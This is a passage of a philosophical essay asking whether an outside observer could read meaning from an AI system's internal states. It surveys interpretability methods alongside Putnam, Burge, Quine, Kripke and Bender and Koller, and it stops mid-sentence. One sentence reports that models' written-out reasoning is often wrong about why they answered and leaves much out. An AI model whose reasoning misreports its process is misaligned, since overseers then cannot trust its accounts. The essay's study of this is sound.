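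The logger gets the network's structure, its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its current activity, its inputs, outputs and history, and perhaps relevant facts about its surroundings. This is much more than the observer has. A full log could be infinite, since anyone who believes that the train is late arguably also believes that the train is late or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. One of Chalmers's remedies is to log only the currently active attitudes. He says that a network holds these in its current activity and its inactive beliefs in its weights. A log of active attitudes would be close to an interpreted record of working memory.

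To translate numbers into sentences, the logger needs a principle for what gives a state its content. Chalmers finds two ideas behind most theories. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a cell in the eye or brain might represent an edge by firing when there is one. The second is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it. These ideas correspond to the two kinds of link in the observer's record, from inputs to states and from states to outputs. Chalmers thinks the first idea works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy. The second works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several answers open. He says nobody has a complete theory, though a partial one might be enough for some systems.

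Chalmers then assesses four existing methods. Causal tracing finds the part of a network that matters for a given fact. Researchers corrupt the words "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt so that the model no longer says the tower is in Paris, then restore pieces of the original activity to see which ones bring the answer back. By altering the layer they find, they can make the model say the tower is in Rome and even recommend a flight there to see it. But the altered model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers also objects that the method handles only one fact at a time, which researchers must choose beforehand.

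A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise when a network's activity carries a certain piece of information. Researchers have used probes to read the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from a network that plays the game. When they changed the activity so that it represented a black piece as white, the network's moves changed to match. Later probes can link a name with a country to give a simple proposition, such as that Greg lives in Italy. But to train a probe, somebody has to know when the proposition is true, which is easy for a board game and much harder for ordinary conversation. The method also works only for states that resemble beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals.

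Sparse auto-encoders are more open-ended, because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. They rewrite a network's activity as a very long list in which nearly every entry is zero. In the largest one made for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million units are active at a time, and one unit responds mainly to the Golden Gate Bridge. Just under half of the units seem to have an interpretation, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Chalmers objects mainly that the method yields concepts and seldom whole propositions. The lens that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026, after Chalmers's paper, has the same limitation, since it gives a list of words.

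The remaining method is to read the reasoning that some models write out before answering. This reasoning resembles a thought log in that it comes in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But Chalmers points out that it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer, and that it probably leaves out much of what went on.

All of these methods depend on people who can already read the language. The researchers knew what "Paris" meant before they looked for it in the network. To train a probe for trains, the observer would have to separate Finnish conversations about trains from the rest, which the observer can't do. The observer could learn what the conversation was about from the labels in a finished thought log, but the understanding would have come from whoever worked out those labels.

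### Could Searle's man learn Chinese?

Çağatay (2019), in *A Fair Version of the Chinese Room*, argues that somebody could learn the language from inside the room, without any labels. He says Searle overlooks how good people are at recognising patterns. Çağatay starts with a version in which pictures accompany the Chinese words, so the word for "apple" comes with pictures of apples and the word for "red" with pictures of red things. The man in the room would soon begin to understand Chinese, but Çağatay calls this version unfair, because the man already knew what an apple was and a computer wouldn't.

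In the "fair" version, the person in the room is an alien who has spent her life on a starship without windows, under different laws of physics. She gets English stories and questions about the Solar System, some simple pictures, and instructions in her own language for writing the answers. She likes the work and stays for months. She notices that "is a planet" follows "Venus" and "Saturn" but not "the Moon", and that every satellite is a satellite of some planet. She finds that "bigger than" puts things in order: anything bigger than Saturn is also bigger than everything smaller than Saturn. The circles in the pictures follow the same order. Çağatay concludes that she understands "bigger than" much as a child does. Her idea of a planet is sketchier, like the idea of a wave function that a layman might get from an advanced physics article.

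Çağatay thinks that the pictures help the alien but aren't necessary. The example of "bigger than" suggests otherwise. "Heavier than" follows the same rule and puts the Sun and its planets in nearly the same order, except that Uranus is bigger than Neptune and Neptune is heavier. From text alone, the alien could learn that English has two such relations and that they order Uranus and Neptune differently, but not which one is about size. A picture would show her which, but only because she can see that one circle is bigger than another, which she presumably learned to do on the starship. So Çağatay seems wrong to say that her understanding doesn't depend on any experience outside the room.

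He also offers newborn babies as evidence, since they make sense of the world from nerve signals without instructions. But a baby can experiment, for example by dropping a spoon to see what happens, while the observer of a conversation can't. When Çağatay returns to Searle's robot, he lets the man inside experiment too, by sending out symbols and checking what comes back.

Çağatay claims only that some aliens would succeed, and admits that others might take the pictures for more symbols and learn nothing. If Searle holds that nobody could ever learn Chinese this way, one success would be enough to refute him. The version that Çağatay dismisses as unfair is the better guide to the observer's case, because the observer is a person and may well have seen an apple or a train. With a few pictures attached to the record, the observer's chances would be good. Without them, the observer could still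 learn a great deal from patterns about how Finnish words and the system's states relate to each other, but would have to guess how some of them connect to familiar things.

### Whether the interpreter only projects

The sceptic suspects that interpreters guess, and find whatever meanings suit them. In the 17th century, for example, the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher read Egyptian hieroglyphs as mystical philosophy, and took the name of one king for a sentence about Osiris, sacred ceremonies and the Nile. The principle of charity might seem to encourage such mistakes, because interpreters who follow it credit other people with beliefs like their own. Lewis imagines somebody objecting that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion. He replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

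Lewis's considered version of charity is less self-centred than it sounds. The interpreter works out what Karl would believe if he reasoned roughly as we do from the evidence he has had, including any errors we would have made in his place. If the only timetable Karl has ever seen is out of date, the interpreter should credit him with a false belief about when the train leaves.

Interpreters also have less freedom than the sceptic supposes, because how they read one sentence limits how they can read others. Suppose the observer guesses that "juna" means "cow". The exchange "Has the cow left?" and "No, it's late" makes some sense. But Generativity requires "juna" to mean "cow" in other conversations too, and that reading will be hard to maintain when somebody reserves a window seat on a juna. Kircher's method had no such check. When Jean-François Champollion deciphered the hieroglyphs in the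 1820s, the sounds he had worked out from a few royal names also spelled out other names that historians already knew. It is hard to see how he could have got that result by reading his own ideas into the signs.

The human in Mrs Gardner's kitchen could not have put a car in the drive by wishful thinking either. But that prediction was about something other than words, and Champollion had Greek texts and a list of kings to check his readings against. The observer can check a reading only against more of the same record. That is enough to rule out the cow, but it might not rule out a ferry, which also has a timetable, tickets and window seats, and is sometimes late. The observer might have to wait a long time for a remark that fitted only one of them, and would have to recognise it, whereas somebody on the platform could just look at what pulled in.

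## The view that what is talked about cannot be found inside the system

An observer who looked at the track could also see which train the traveller was asking about. Some philosophers doubt that anything inside the traveller or the system could show this. Ludwig Wittgenstein expresses the doubt in *Philosophie der Psychologie*, which older editions of his *Philosophical Investigations* print as part II. He writes that if God had looked into our minds, God "would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of".

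### Wittgenstein's remark about God

The remark follows several examples of what it is to mean something. In one, somebody says "Wait for me by the bank", and the listener asks whether the speaker meant a particular bank when he said the word. Wittgenstein thinks the question is about the moment of speaking, but not about any experience the speaker had then. He compares it with asking a man whether, on his way to see someone, he intended to tell that person a certain thing. The man could have intended it all the way there while thinking about something else.

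In the next example, two people say that at a certain word they both thought of "him". Wittgenstein supposes that each silently said the same words to himself. He says these words would be "only a germ", because they can express a thought of that man only as part of a language and a context. The remark about God comes next. God might find the name "Smith" in both minds, and perhaps a picture of a man with a moustache, but these would not identify the man, because there are many Smiths and some of them have moustaches.

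*Wittgensteinian content-externalism* (Sorgiovanni, 2019) develops a similar case into an argument. Somebody hears "Smith is coming tonight" and takes it to be about Smith A, not Smith B. An image of Smith A may have come to mind, but the hearer could have understood the words the same way without one. Even an image could not by itself make the thought about Smith A, because any image can be taken in more than one way. For example, nearly everyone sees a certain drawing as an arrow pointing right, but nothing in the drawing rules out taking it to point left. Sorgiovanni concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on a social setting, a form of externalism.

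McDonough (2019), in *Wittgenstein's "Private Language Argument" and the Issue of God's Omniscience*, points out that the remark denies only that God could find out what we are talking about by looking into our minds. God might still know everything, since he might find this out in some other way, such as by also watching what we do in public. McDonough also considers a reading based on Saul Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein, on which a mind contains no fact about what its owner means. On that reading, God could still know everything because there is no such fact to know.

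Kripke's reading seems to fit this passage less well, at least if it means that there is no fact anywhere about whom the two people meant. Wittgenstein never doubts that they were speaking of somebody. A little earlier he says that a law court might ask how someone meant a word, and could infer the answer from "certain facts". Presumably these include what the speaker had been talking about, whom he knew and what he did next. If so, God cannot see whom they meant because he looks into their minds instead of at facts like these.

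Wittgenstein also denies that other people's thoughts are inaccessible to us. He describes a game of guessing thoughts. In one version, he tells A something in a language B doesn't understand, and B has to guess what it means. B is in much the same position as the observer. In another version, a man does a jigsaw puzzle out of sight while someone else guesses his thoughts, such as "Now where is this bit?" The guess can be right even if the man wasn't talking to himself. To explain what makes a guess right, Wittgenstein points to the thinker's truthful admission, not to a correct description of a process inside him. This is a problem for the observer, who has nobody to ask and so might guess right without being able to confirm it.

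Even in ordinary conversation, what people are talking about can depend on their surroundings. Suppose the railway puts identical copies of the system in Tampere and Oulu. One morning a traveller at each station asks, "Onko juna jo lähtenyt?" and hears, "Ei, se on myöhässä." The two records match code for code, with 4417, 0926 and 3308 in the same places, but one conversation is about a train to Helsinki and the other is about a train to Rovaniemi. Even an observer who knew perfect Finnish could not tell from the records which was which.

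### Twin Earth

"Juna" means "train" in both cities, but Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argues that the meaning of a general word can also depend on where its speakers live. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth in nearly every respect, and where people speak English. The liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is a different compound from H2O, with a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. Nobody could tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures.

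Putnam then goes back to 1750, when chemists on neither planet knew what was in their lakes. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts, feelings and interior monologue. The argument has three steps:

1. Oscar and his double are in the same psychological state in the "narrow" sense, meaning a state that doesn't require anything to exist except the person in it. (Jealousy of a neighbour is not narrow, because it requires a neighbour.)
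2. Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O and not of XYZ, while his double's is true of XYZ and not of H2O.
3. A speaker's narrow psychological state therefore doesn't determine what his words are true of.

Step 2 needs the most defence. An opponent could say that "water" was true of both liquids in 1750, since either man would have called either of them water. Putnam replies that when people point at a glass and say "this liquid is called water", they mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, provided that it is also the same liquid as most of what they and their neighbours call water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, they take the definition back. It may take a lot of chemistry to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, but whether they are the same doesn't depend on anyone having found out. So an Englishman in 1750 who called XYZ water would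 have been wrong, although Putnam estimates that scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

Oscar's body is mostly water, so strictly he can't have an exact copy on a planet that has none. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. In one, Twin Earthians make their saucepans out of molybdenum and call it "aluminum". A metallurgist could easily tell the two metals apart, but Putnam supposes that ordinary cooks couldn't. In another, Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms. If people on Twin Earth swap the two words, his double there is talking about beeches when he says "elm", even though nothing in his head is different.

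An observer who watched both Oscars would get the same record twice. Even if the observer worked out that both men were talking about the clear liquid in the lakes, nothing in either record could show that the lakes hold different liquids. In Putnam's story, a spaceship from Earth visits Twin Earth, and the crew at first assume that "water" means there what it means at home. They correct themselves when they examine the liquid, rather than anyone's brain, and discover that it is XYZ.

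### Burge's arthritis case

Putnam's two planets contain different liquids, whereas Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changes only how other people use a word. He begins with a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it stiffens the joints. The man also thinks it has spread to his thigh. When he says so, his doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

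Burge next imagines that the same man had lived in a different community. Until he tells the doctor about his thigh, he has the same body, diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. But doctors, dictionary-writers and informed laymen there also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the last step, Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis in the second community, whereas in the first he had a false one. The word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there, the man knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. Sorgiovanni calls the wider group of ailments "tharthritis", and the man in the second community correctly believes that he has it in his thigh.

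Burge lists "whatever sequences of states (non-intentionally described) mediated his input and output" among the things that are the same for both men. This is almost exactly what the raw display with links shows. The observer would therefore have identical records from the two men, even though, if Burge is right, they would be thinking and talking about different things.

However, the records may soon differ. One doctor says that arthritis can't occur in the thigh, and the other presumably examines the thigh. An observer following the conversation would learn from the first reply how doctors use the word. Burge remarks that the patient's beliefs would still have differed if he had died before the doctor answered. But the observer can also study other patients and doctors. A community's use of a word consists largely of conversations, so with enough of them the observer might discover Burge's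 difference, whereas conversations in 1750 could not have revealed the difference between H2O and XYZ.

Some philosophers reject Burge's description of the patient. According to Sorgiovanni, Hans-Johann Glock and John Preston accept that people would casually say the man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but if asked exactly what he believes, they would say something more like "some rheumatoid inflammation". Donald Davidson, who described the interpreter of Kurt's German, agrees. He imagines wrongly believing that arthritis must come from calcium deposits, while his friend Arthur knows better. Both say that Carl has arthritis. Anyone reporting their statements to a doctor by telephone should mention Davidson's odd idea of the disease, which Davidson takes to show that he and Arthur don't have quite the same thought.

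If they are right, the patient might have the same belief in both communities, and the observer could hope to find it inside him. But the patient drops his claim as soon as the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he meant to use the word as doctors do. The objection is also about what he privately believes, whereas the observer wants to know what the conversation is about. The doctor and patient are talking about arthritis if that is what the word means in their community, even if the patient has a muddled idea of it.

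Burge later extended his argument to people who fully understand how others use a word. Sorgiovanni describes Burge's example of Tom, an expert speaker who comes to suspect that the things everybody calls sofas are religious artefacts. Tom is mistaken on Earth, but his double, who thinks exactly as he does, lives on a twin planet where the things that look like sofas are religious artefacts, so the double is right. The two men are thinking about different kinds of object, though neither has misunderstood a word.

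Putnam summed up his argument by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading. On Burge's view, the content is in the head, but what makes it that content is partly outside. Similarly, a banknote may be in somebody's wallet, but whether it is genuine depends on who printed it, so an observer could not identify a perfect forgery by examining the note alone.

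### Whether inputs and outputs close the gap

The observer has inputs and outputs, which Fallon's device for reading brains lacked, but how much they help depends largely on where one measures them. At the surface of the system, an input is a string of letters, a sound at the ear or a pattern of light on a camera. Its cause may be a train, a guard or a glass of water. A camera beside a lake on Twin Earth would send back the same numbers as one beside the matching lake on Earth, so adding those numbers to the record would not show the observer which of Putnam's two liquids the system was talking about.

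If the record also named the causes, for example by noting that the light at 10:42 came from a glass of H2O, that would settle the matter, but only because somebody else had tested the glass. Outputs raise the same difficulty. The description "his arm moved forward and his fingers closed" is true of both Oscars, but only one of them picked up a glass of water.

How far back the record goes also matters. Imagine that Oscar's double moves to Earth and asks for a glass of water on his first morning. The liquid he now sees and drinks is H2O, as it is for Oscar. But he learned the word from people who used it for XYZ, so on Putnam's account he is asking for XYZ. An observer who knew the causes of every recent input would still get this wrong without knowing where he grew up. After thirty years on Earth, he might well mean H2O, though it would be hard to say when this changed.

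Names depend on history in a more familiar way. Suppose each of the two stations has a guard called Matti, and the system at each says, "Matti on myöhässä." Each system learned the name two years ago, when somebody told it about a new colleague. If the record covers only this month, the observer sees the name but not how the system learned it. A record going back two years would include the introduction, perhaps with a surname and a home town, and might leave only one man who fits. That would help the observer much more than another month of remarks about Matti's lateness.

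Even a record from birth wouldn't show what Burge's patient means by his words, because Burge gives him the same physical history in both communities. But real alternatives are seldom so well matched. By 1850 the chemists on Earth and Twin Earth would be writing different things about their lakes. An observer who read enough Finnish chemistry might learn that "vesi" (water) goes with "vety" (hydrogen) and "happi" (oxygen), though the observer would still have to find out what those two words referred to. Twin Earth shows that two perfectly matched records can be about different things, but it is poor evidence that an observer on Earth who knows what is in the lakes would be misled by either record.

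### What the twins share

One reply is that the Oscars must have something important in common. Each is thirsty, believes that the glass in front of him contains a thirst-quenching liquid that he calls "water", and reaches for it. It would be strange if the two men had quite different reasons for doing so. Many philosophers therefore say that the two men share "narrow" content, besides the "wide" content that differs between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that doesn't depend on the individual's environment. Jackson and Rey (1998), in *Mind and meaning*, describe it as what people who are identical "from the skin in" would have in common wherever they lived. According to *Content, Mental*, Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar both accepted in 1987 that Oscar and his double have different wide contents, and added a narrow content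 that the two share.

If narrow content exists, a good enough observer could hope to read it from inside the system. But philosophers dispute whether it exists, and it is hard to say what it would be. Suppose we describe what both Oscars have in mind as "the clear liquid in the lakes". On some other imagined planet, "lake" could be true of something slightly different, and the same problem can arise for every other word in the description. If none of the words can be kept, narrow content may be only a pattern of connections among states, and the observer would have the only kind of description that Searle's followers said was available.

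A more promising suggestion compares narrow content to the meaning of "here". Anyone who knows English knows that "here" refers to the place where the speaker is, even without knowing where that is. Similarly, the Oscars might share a rule that "water" refers to whatever liquid fills the lakes around its speakers. An observer could learn this rule from inside the system and would then need to know only the surroundings to identify the liquid. The externalist is still right on the main point, because the rule alone doesn't determine what anyone is talking about. And even if the rule is fixed inside the system, it may be hard to find there, especially for someone who starts with a column of codes.

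### Facts about the surroundings

So it seems natural to tell the observer where the system is. Chalmers gives his thought logger facts about the environment for this sort of reason, and Putnam's space travellers learned such facts by examining the liquid. Often a few facts are enough. For example, an observer who already understood that a train was late could work out which one from the word "Oulu" and a timetable.

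The reply gives up the claim that the record is enough, but an externalist needn't object to it. Putnam and Burge deny that inner states settle what people mean, but neither says that an observer with other sources couldn't find out. The practical problem is that giving the observer some facts about the surroundings also gives them much of the language. Burge says that any dictionary could have corrected his patient, and an English-speaking observer given a Finnish–English dictionary to settle one doubtful word could look up all the others too.

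### How much the difference matters

Someone could also follow a conversation well enough without knowing exactly what its words are true of. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam imagines a man on Twin Earth who says, "There is a glass of water on the table." Putnam would translate this into the same English words, sometimes adding a footnote that the liquid is really XYZ, depending on why he was translating. He thinks a dictionary should treat the two uses of "water" as different in meaning, but that good translators don't rely too heavily on dictionaries.

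An observer who left out the footnote would still know that there was something to drink and where it was. Putnam can talk about elms without being able to recognise one, and an observer shouldn't have to know more than the people having the conversation. But Putnam's "elm" refers to elms partly because he belongs to a community in which other people can tell an elm from a beech. The observer doesn't belong to the Finnish-speaking community, and so may have only a vague idea of a tree, without the connection that makes Putnam's word refer to elms.

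Partial understanding may leave out something that matters. Davidson's distant doctor, who has to diagnose by telephone, would want to hear about the calcium deposits. An observer who understood every word of the exchange in Oulu but didn't know it took place there could report that the train was late and that the traveller hadn't missed it, but couldn't say which train to wait for.

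## Whether states, inputs and outputs fix a single reading

An observer who can't rule out that the conversation is about ferries still has more than one possible reading of the record, and a longer record may not reduce them to one. A conversation about trains has too many possible readings to count, so it helps to begin with a much smaller conversation.

### Three objects in three boxes

A system talks in Chinese about a ball, a key and a coin. The objects are in a red box, a blue box and a green box, one to a box, and people sometimes move them around. The system's memory has three slots, which hold the codes K1, K2 and K3, one code to a slot. The observer knows no Chinese, but somebody has explained that each slot stands for a box and each code for an object. There are six ways to match the slots with the boxes and six to match the codes with the objects, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 readings.

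Linking the memory to Chinese words doesn't rule out any of these readings as long as the boxes and the objects play interchangeable parts in the conversation. Suppose the record shows that K2 goes with the word "qiú" and slot 1 with the word "hóng". The observer can now translate between the memory and Chinese, but "qiú" could still mean "ball", "key" or "coin". If people say the same sorts of things about all three objects, then swapping "ball" and "key" throughout a reading produces another reading that fits every sentence equally well. More sentences of the same kind wouldn't rule out either reading.

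It helps much more to look at the boxes while reading the slots. The observer does this three times:

| Scene | Red box | Blue box | Green box | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball | key | coin | K2 | K3 | K1 | 6 |
| 2 | key | ball | coin | K3 | K2 | K1 | 2 |
| 3 | key | coin | ball | K3 | K1 | K2 | 1 |

After scene 1, any of the six ways of matching slots with boxes is still possible, but each of them now settles what the codes mean. If slot 1 is the red box, for example, K2 must be the ball. The later scenes then rule out five of the six:

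| Reading | Slots 1, 2, 3 | K1 | K2 | K3 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red, blue, green | coin | ball | key | nowhere |
| B | red, green, blue | key | ball | coin | scene 2: puts the coin in the red box |
| C | blue, red, green | coin | key | ball | scene 3: puts the ball in the blue box |
| D | blue, green, red | ball | key | coin | scene 2: puts the coin in the blue box |
| E | green, red, blue | key | coin | ball | scene 2: puts the ball in the green box |
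| F | green, blue, red | ball | coin | key | scene 2: puts the key in the green box |

Between scenes 1 and 2, the ball and the key change places, and so do the codes in slots 1 and 2. The coin and K1 stay where they are, so K1 must be the coin and slot 3 the green box. But the swap doesn't show which of the other two codes is the ball and which is the key, so readings A and C both still fit. In scene 3, only the key stays in its box and only K3 stays in its slot, so K3 is the key and slot 1 is the red box.

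The observer narrowed 36 readings to one with three glances, but someone had already ruled out many others by explaining that the slots stand for boxes and the codes for objects. Without that explanation, the slots might stand for objects and the codes for boxes, which adds another 36 readings. One of these also fits all three scenes. In it, slots 1, 2 and 3 are the key, the ball and the coin, and K1, K2 and K3 are the green, blue and red boxes. In scene 1, K2 in slot 1 then means that the key is in the blue box, which it is. To rule this reading out, the observer would need a fourth scene, such as one with the ball in the red box, the coin in the blue and the key in the green. The slots would then hold K2, K1 and K3, and the rival reading would wrongly put the key in the blue box.

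The explanation also gave the observer the topic. The observer did not have to work out whether the memory was about boxes, or whether K2 in slot 1 meant that the ball was in the red box now, had been there a minute ago, or ought to be there. More scenes might have settled some of these questions, but only for an observer who had thought of the alternatives.

### Arguments that some choice always remains

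The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. On this view, we know the pattern of relations among things, but not what the things or the relations are. Newman objected that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection of things can have any structure if it is large enough.

Suppose a relation R holds among the members of a set A, and a set B has just as many members. We can pair each member *a* of A with a different member *f*(*a*) of B, and define a relation R′ that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when R holds between *a* and *b*. B then has the same structure as A, so an observer who knows only that the memory shares its structure with something can't tell which set of that size the memory is about.

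The usual reply to Newman's objection is to specify the relation. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) points out that the objection applies only to the claim that *some* relation or other has the right structure, and that Newman himself suggested a remedy. The objection didn't apply to the observer of the boxes because the relation was lying in a box, which anybody can see. An observer who has only the record can't see how trains are related to platforms.

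Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, would also require the system to use the match. Rats have "place cells", each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain spot. Cells for neighbouring spots excite one another strongly, and in several models of route-planning the brain uses this to find a short way home. If those models are right, the match between cells and places helps explain how the rat gets home, whereas a match between the same cells and a set of singers would not. Similarly, the slots are about the boxes if the match between them explains how the system can tell people where the key is.

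This is a good reply to Newman, but it also requires the observer to look in the box to find out whether the system is right about the key. Williams also warns that a system's states may match the world only because they match something else that does. A language model's states for Finnish towns might resemble a map simply because writing about Finland does, in which case the model may be using the pattern in the writing.

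W. V. Quine thought that even somebody who could see everything the speakers see would still have some choice of translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because those parts are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But that requires a translation of "same", and a linguist who prefers rabbit parts can take the speakers' word to mean "part of the same animal as". Reading A has the same difficulty, since the undetached parts of the coin were in the green box whenever the coin was.

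Quine claims more broadly that two complete translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet give conflicting meanings to some sentences. He adds that no further fact would settle which manual was right.

The best reply I know of to the rabbit parts comes from Gareth Evans, who in 1975 looked at how words combine. A white tail on a brown rabbit is a white rabbit part. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", people should be willing to call the tail a white gavagai, and if they aren't, that counts against the translation. Quine's linguist could keep the translation by taking "white" to mean "part of a white animal", but would then need a different translation for white snow. These changes make the rules longer without helping anyone understand the speakers better. Quine would answer that a simpler manual is more convenient but no more correct. The observer may not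 need to settle this, because someone who thinks the conversation is about undetached coin parts will still look for them in the right box.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), produces stranger readings. It starts with a reading on which everything the system says is true, and with any shuffle π of all the objects in the world. If the name "*a*" referred to *x* and the predicate "F" was true of the things in a set S, then on the new reading "*a*" refers to π(*x*) and "F" is true of the things in π(S). Since π(*x*) is in π(S) exactly when *x* is in S, "*a* is F" is true in the same cases as before. The same goes for every longer sentence.

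Suppose that the shuffle swaps the ball and the key. K2 now refers to the key, and "being in slot 1" is now true of the key when the ball is in the red box, and of the ball when the key is in the red box. On this reading the memory is correct in scene 1, even though the key is in the blue box. No later scene can rule this reading out, because the meaning of "being in slot 1" has been adjusted to match the swap. The only reason it wasn't among the 36 readings is that each slot had to stand for a box.

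One might reply that K2 refers to the ball because moving the ball makes K2 change slots. Putnam says this only adds another sentence to reinterpret, since a shuffled reading can also give "makes" and "refers" new meanings. David Lewis answered in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the constraint is for the right causal connection to hold, whatever words anybody uses for it, not for some sentence about causes to be true.

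Lewis also held that words refer to natural properties in preference to others, where a natural property is one whose bearers really resemble one another. Being in the red box is a fairly natural property. The shuffled reading replaces it with a property that the key has when the ball is in the red box, the ball has when the key is, and the coin has when the coin is, and that property is not even fairly natural. So on his view the ordinary reading is better, even though both readings make everything true. Some philosophers find this preference mysterious, but Lewis regarded it as part of what makes an interpretation correct, just as charity is.

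But naturalness doesn't help with ordinary doubts. After scene 2 the observer couldn't choose between readings A and C by asking whether red boxes are more natural than blue ones, only by looking at the boxes again. So the observer needs evidence to rule out sensible readings that are wrong, as well as a preference for natural properties to rule out the bizarre readings that evidence can't.

Saul Kripke's sceptic, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is concerned with cases that haven't come up yet. Somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise, in which case she should have said 5. None of her earlier answers rules this out. Her dispositions don't either, according to Kripke, because people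 are also disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. In the same way, K2 might stand for the ball in the first thousand scenes and for the key after that.

Lewis's reply works here too, since adding is more natural than "quadding". Kripke had rejected a similar appeal to simplicity, arguing that simplicity can help somebody choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because he counts naturalness among the things that make it a fact that she meant "plus".

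Someone who can see how a system works has a further reply. Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* describes a small neural network, studied by Neel Nanda and colleagues, that had learned to add on a clock face. It used a general method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. A network that computed "quus" would need extra machinery for numbers from 57 upwards, and a researcher could look for it. Kripke would say that this shows what the network will answer but not what it ought to answer, since any machine can break down. His own solution is to look at whether other people accept a speaker's answers. An observer with enough conversations could do that by noting who corrects whom. But the display shows only working memory, so an observer would need more than the record to look for the extra machinery.

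### The octopus

These philosophers worry mostly about readings that nobody would think of. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubt that a learner who has only words could find even the obvious reading. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it nearly always concerns something outside language.

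In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what to suggest. Bender and Koller conclude that it never learned what the words meant, so it couldn't pick out the coconut if shown a coconut and a mango.

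This was a poor forecast about machines. Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave useless advice about the bear, and they argued that no model trained only to predict text could do simple arithmetic. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen soon got correct sums from the next model, GPT-3, and, after some work on the prompts, reasonable advice about bears. Chatbots now handle such questions easily, though most have also been trained on pictures and human feedback. Their training text also includes a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus had only the two castaways' messages.

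Michael thinks such results miss the point, because Bender and Koller meant the octopus to illustrate what its training leaves out, not to serve as a test. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that, as a test, it would have much the same drawbacks as the Turing test. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes a version in which A never notices anything wrong, yet the octopus's messages still have no meaning of their own. If that is right, what the octopus says can't settle whether it understands, and much depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows if meaning has to involve something outside language. But it adds that, on this definition, a translation program could build a rich model of the world from text alone, consult it about every sentence, and still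 be working without meaning.

The observer differs from the octopus in having lived on land. Somebody who already knows about coconuts and bears only has to find out which words go with them, as Harnad's codebreakers did. Bender and Koller say little about such a learner, but some of their evidence is discouraging even so. They cite a remark in a study from 1976 that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Those children knew plenty about the world and had pictures too. (They also presumably weren't trying to learn German, as the observer would be.)

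How much the observer could work out from words alone depends on how differently those words are used. The three objects in the boxes were interchangeable only because the example was built that way. Real Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and it uses "bǎ" for keys, as for knives and umbrellas, but "méi" for coins, as for medals and stamps. People also mention keys along with doors, and coins along with prices. An observer who knew that the three words meant "ball", "key" and "coin" in some order could use such differences to tell them apart, provided the observer could also work out enough of the surrounding words.

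Patterns in talk don't quite match patterns in the world, though. People mention what is worth mentioning, so they may write "black sheep" more readily than "white sheep". Michael calls this reporting bias and suggests that "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". An observer who assumed that the most common description was the most accurate would make mistakes.

### Matching two codes without a key

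Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that uneven structure can be enough to match one code with another. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a passage of text, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models give the same passage completely different lists. They imagine a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings from an unknown model. The thief doesn't have the passages and can't use that model, but can experiment with another one.

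Their method, vec2vec, trains a program to turn one model's lists into the other's without a single example of the same passage in both. It works by imposing several conditions:

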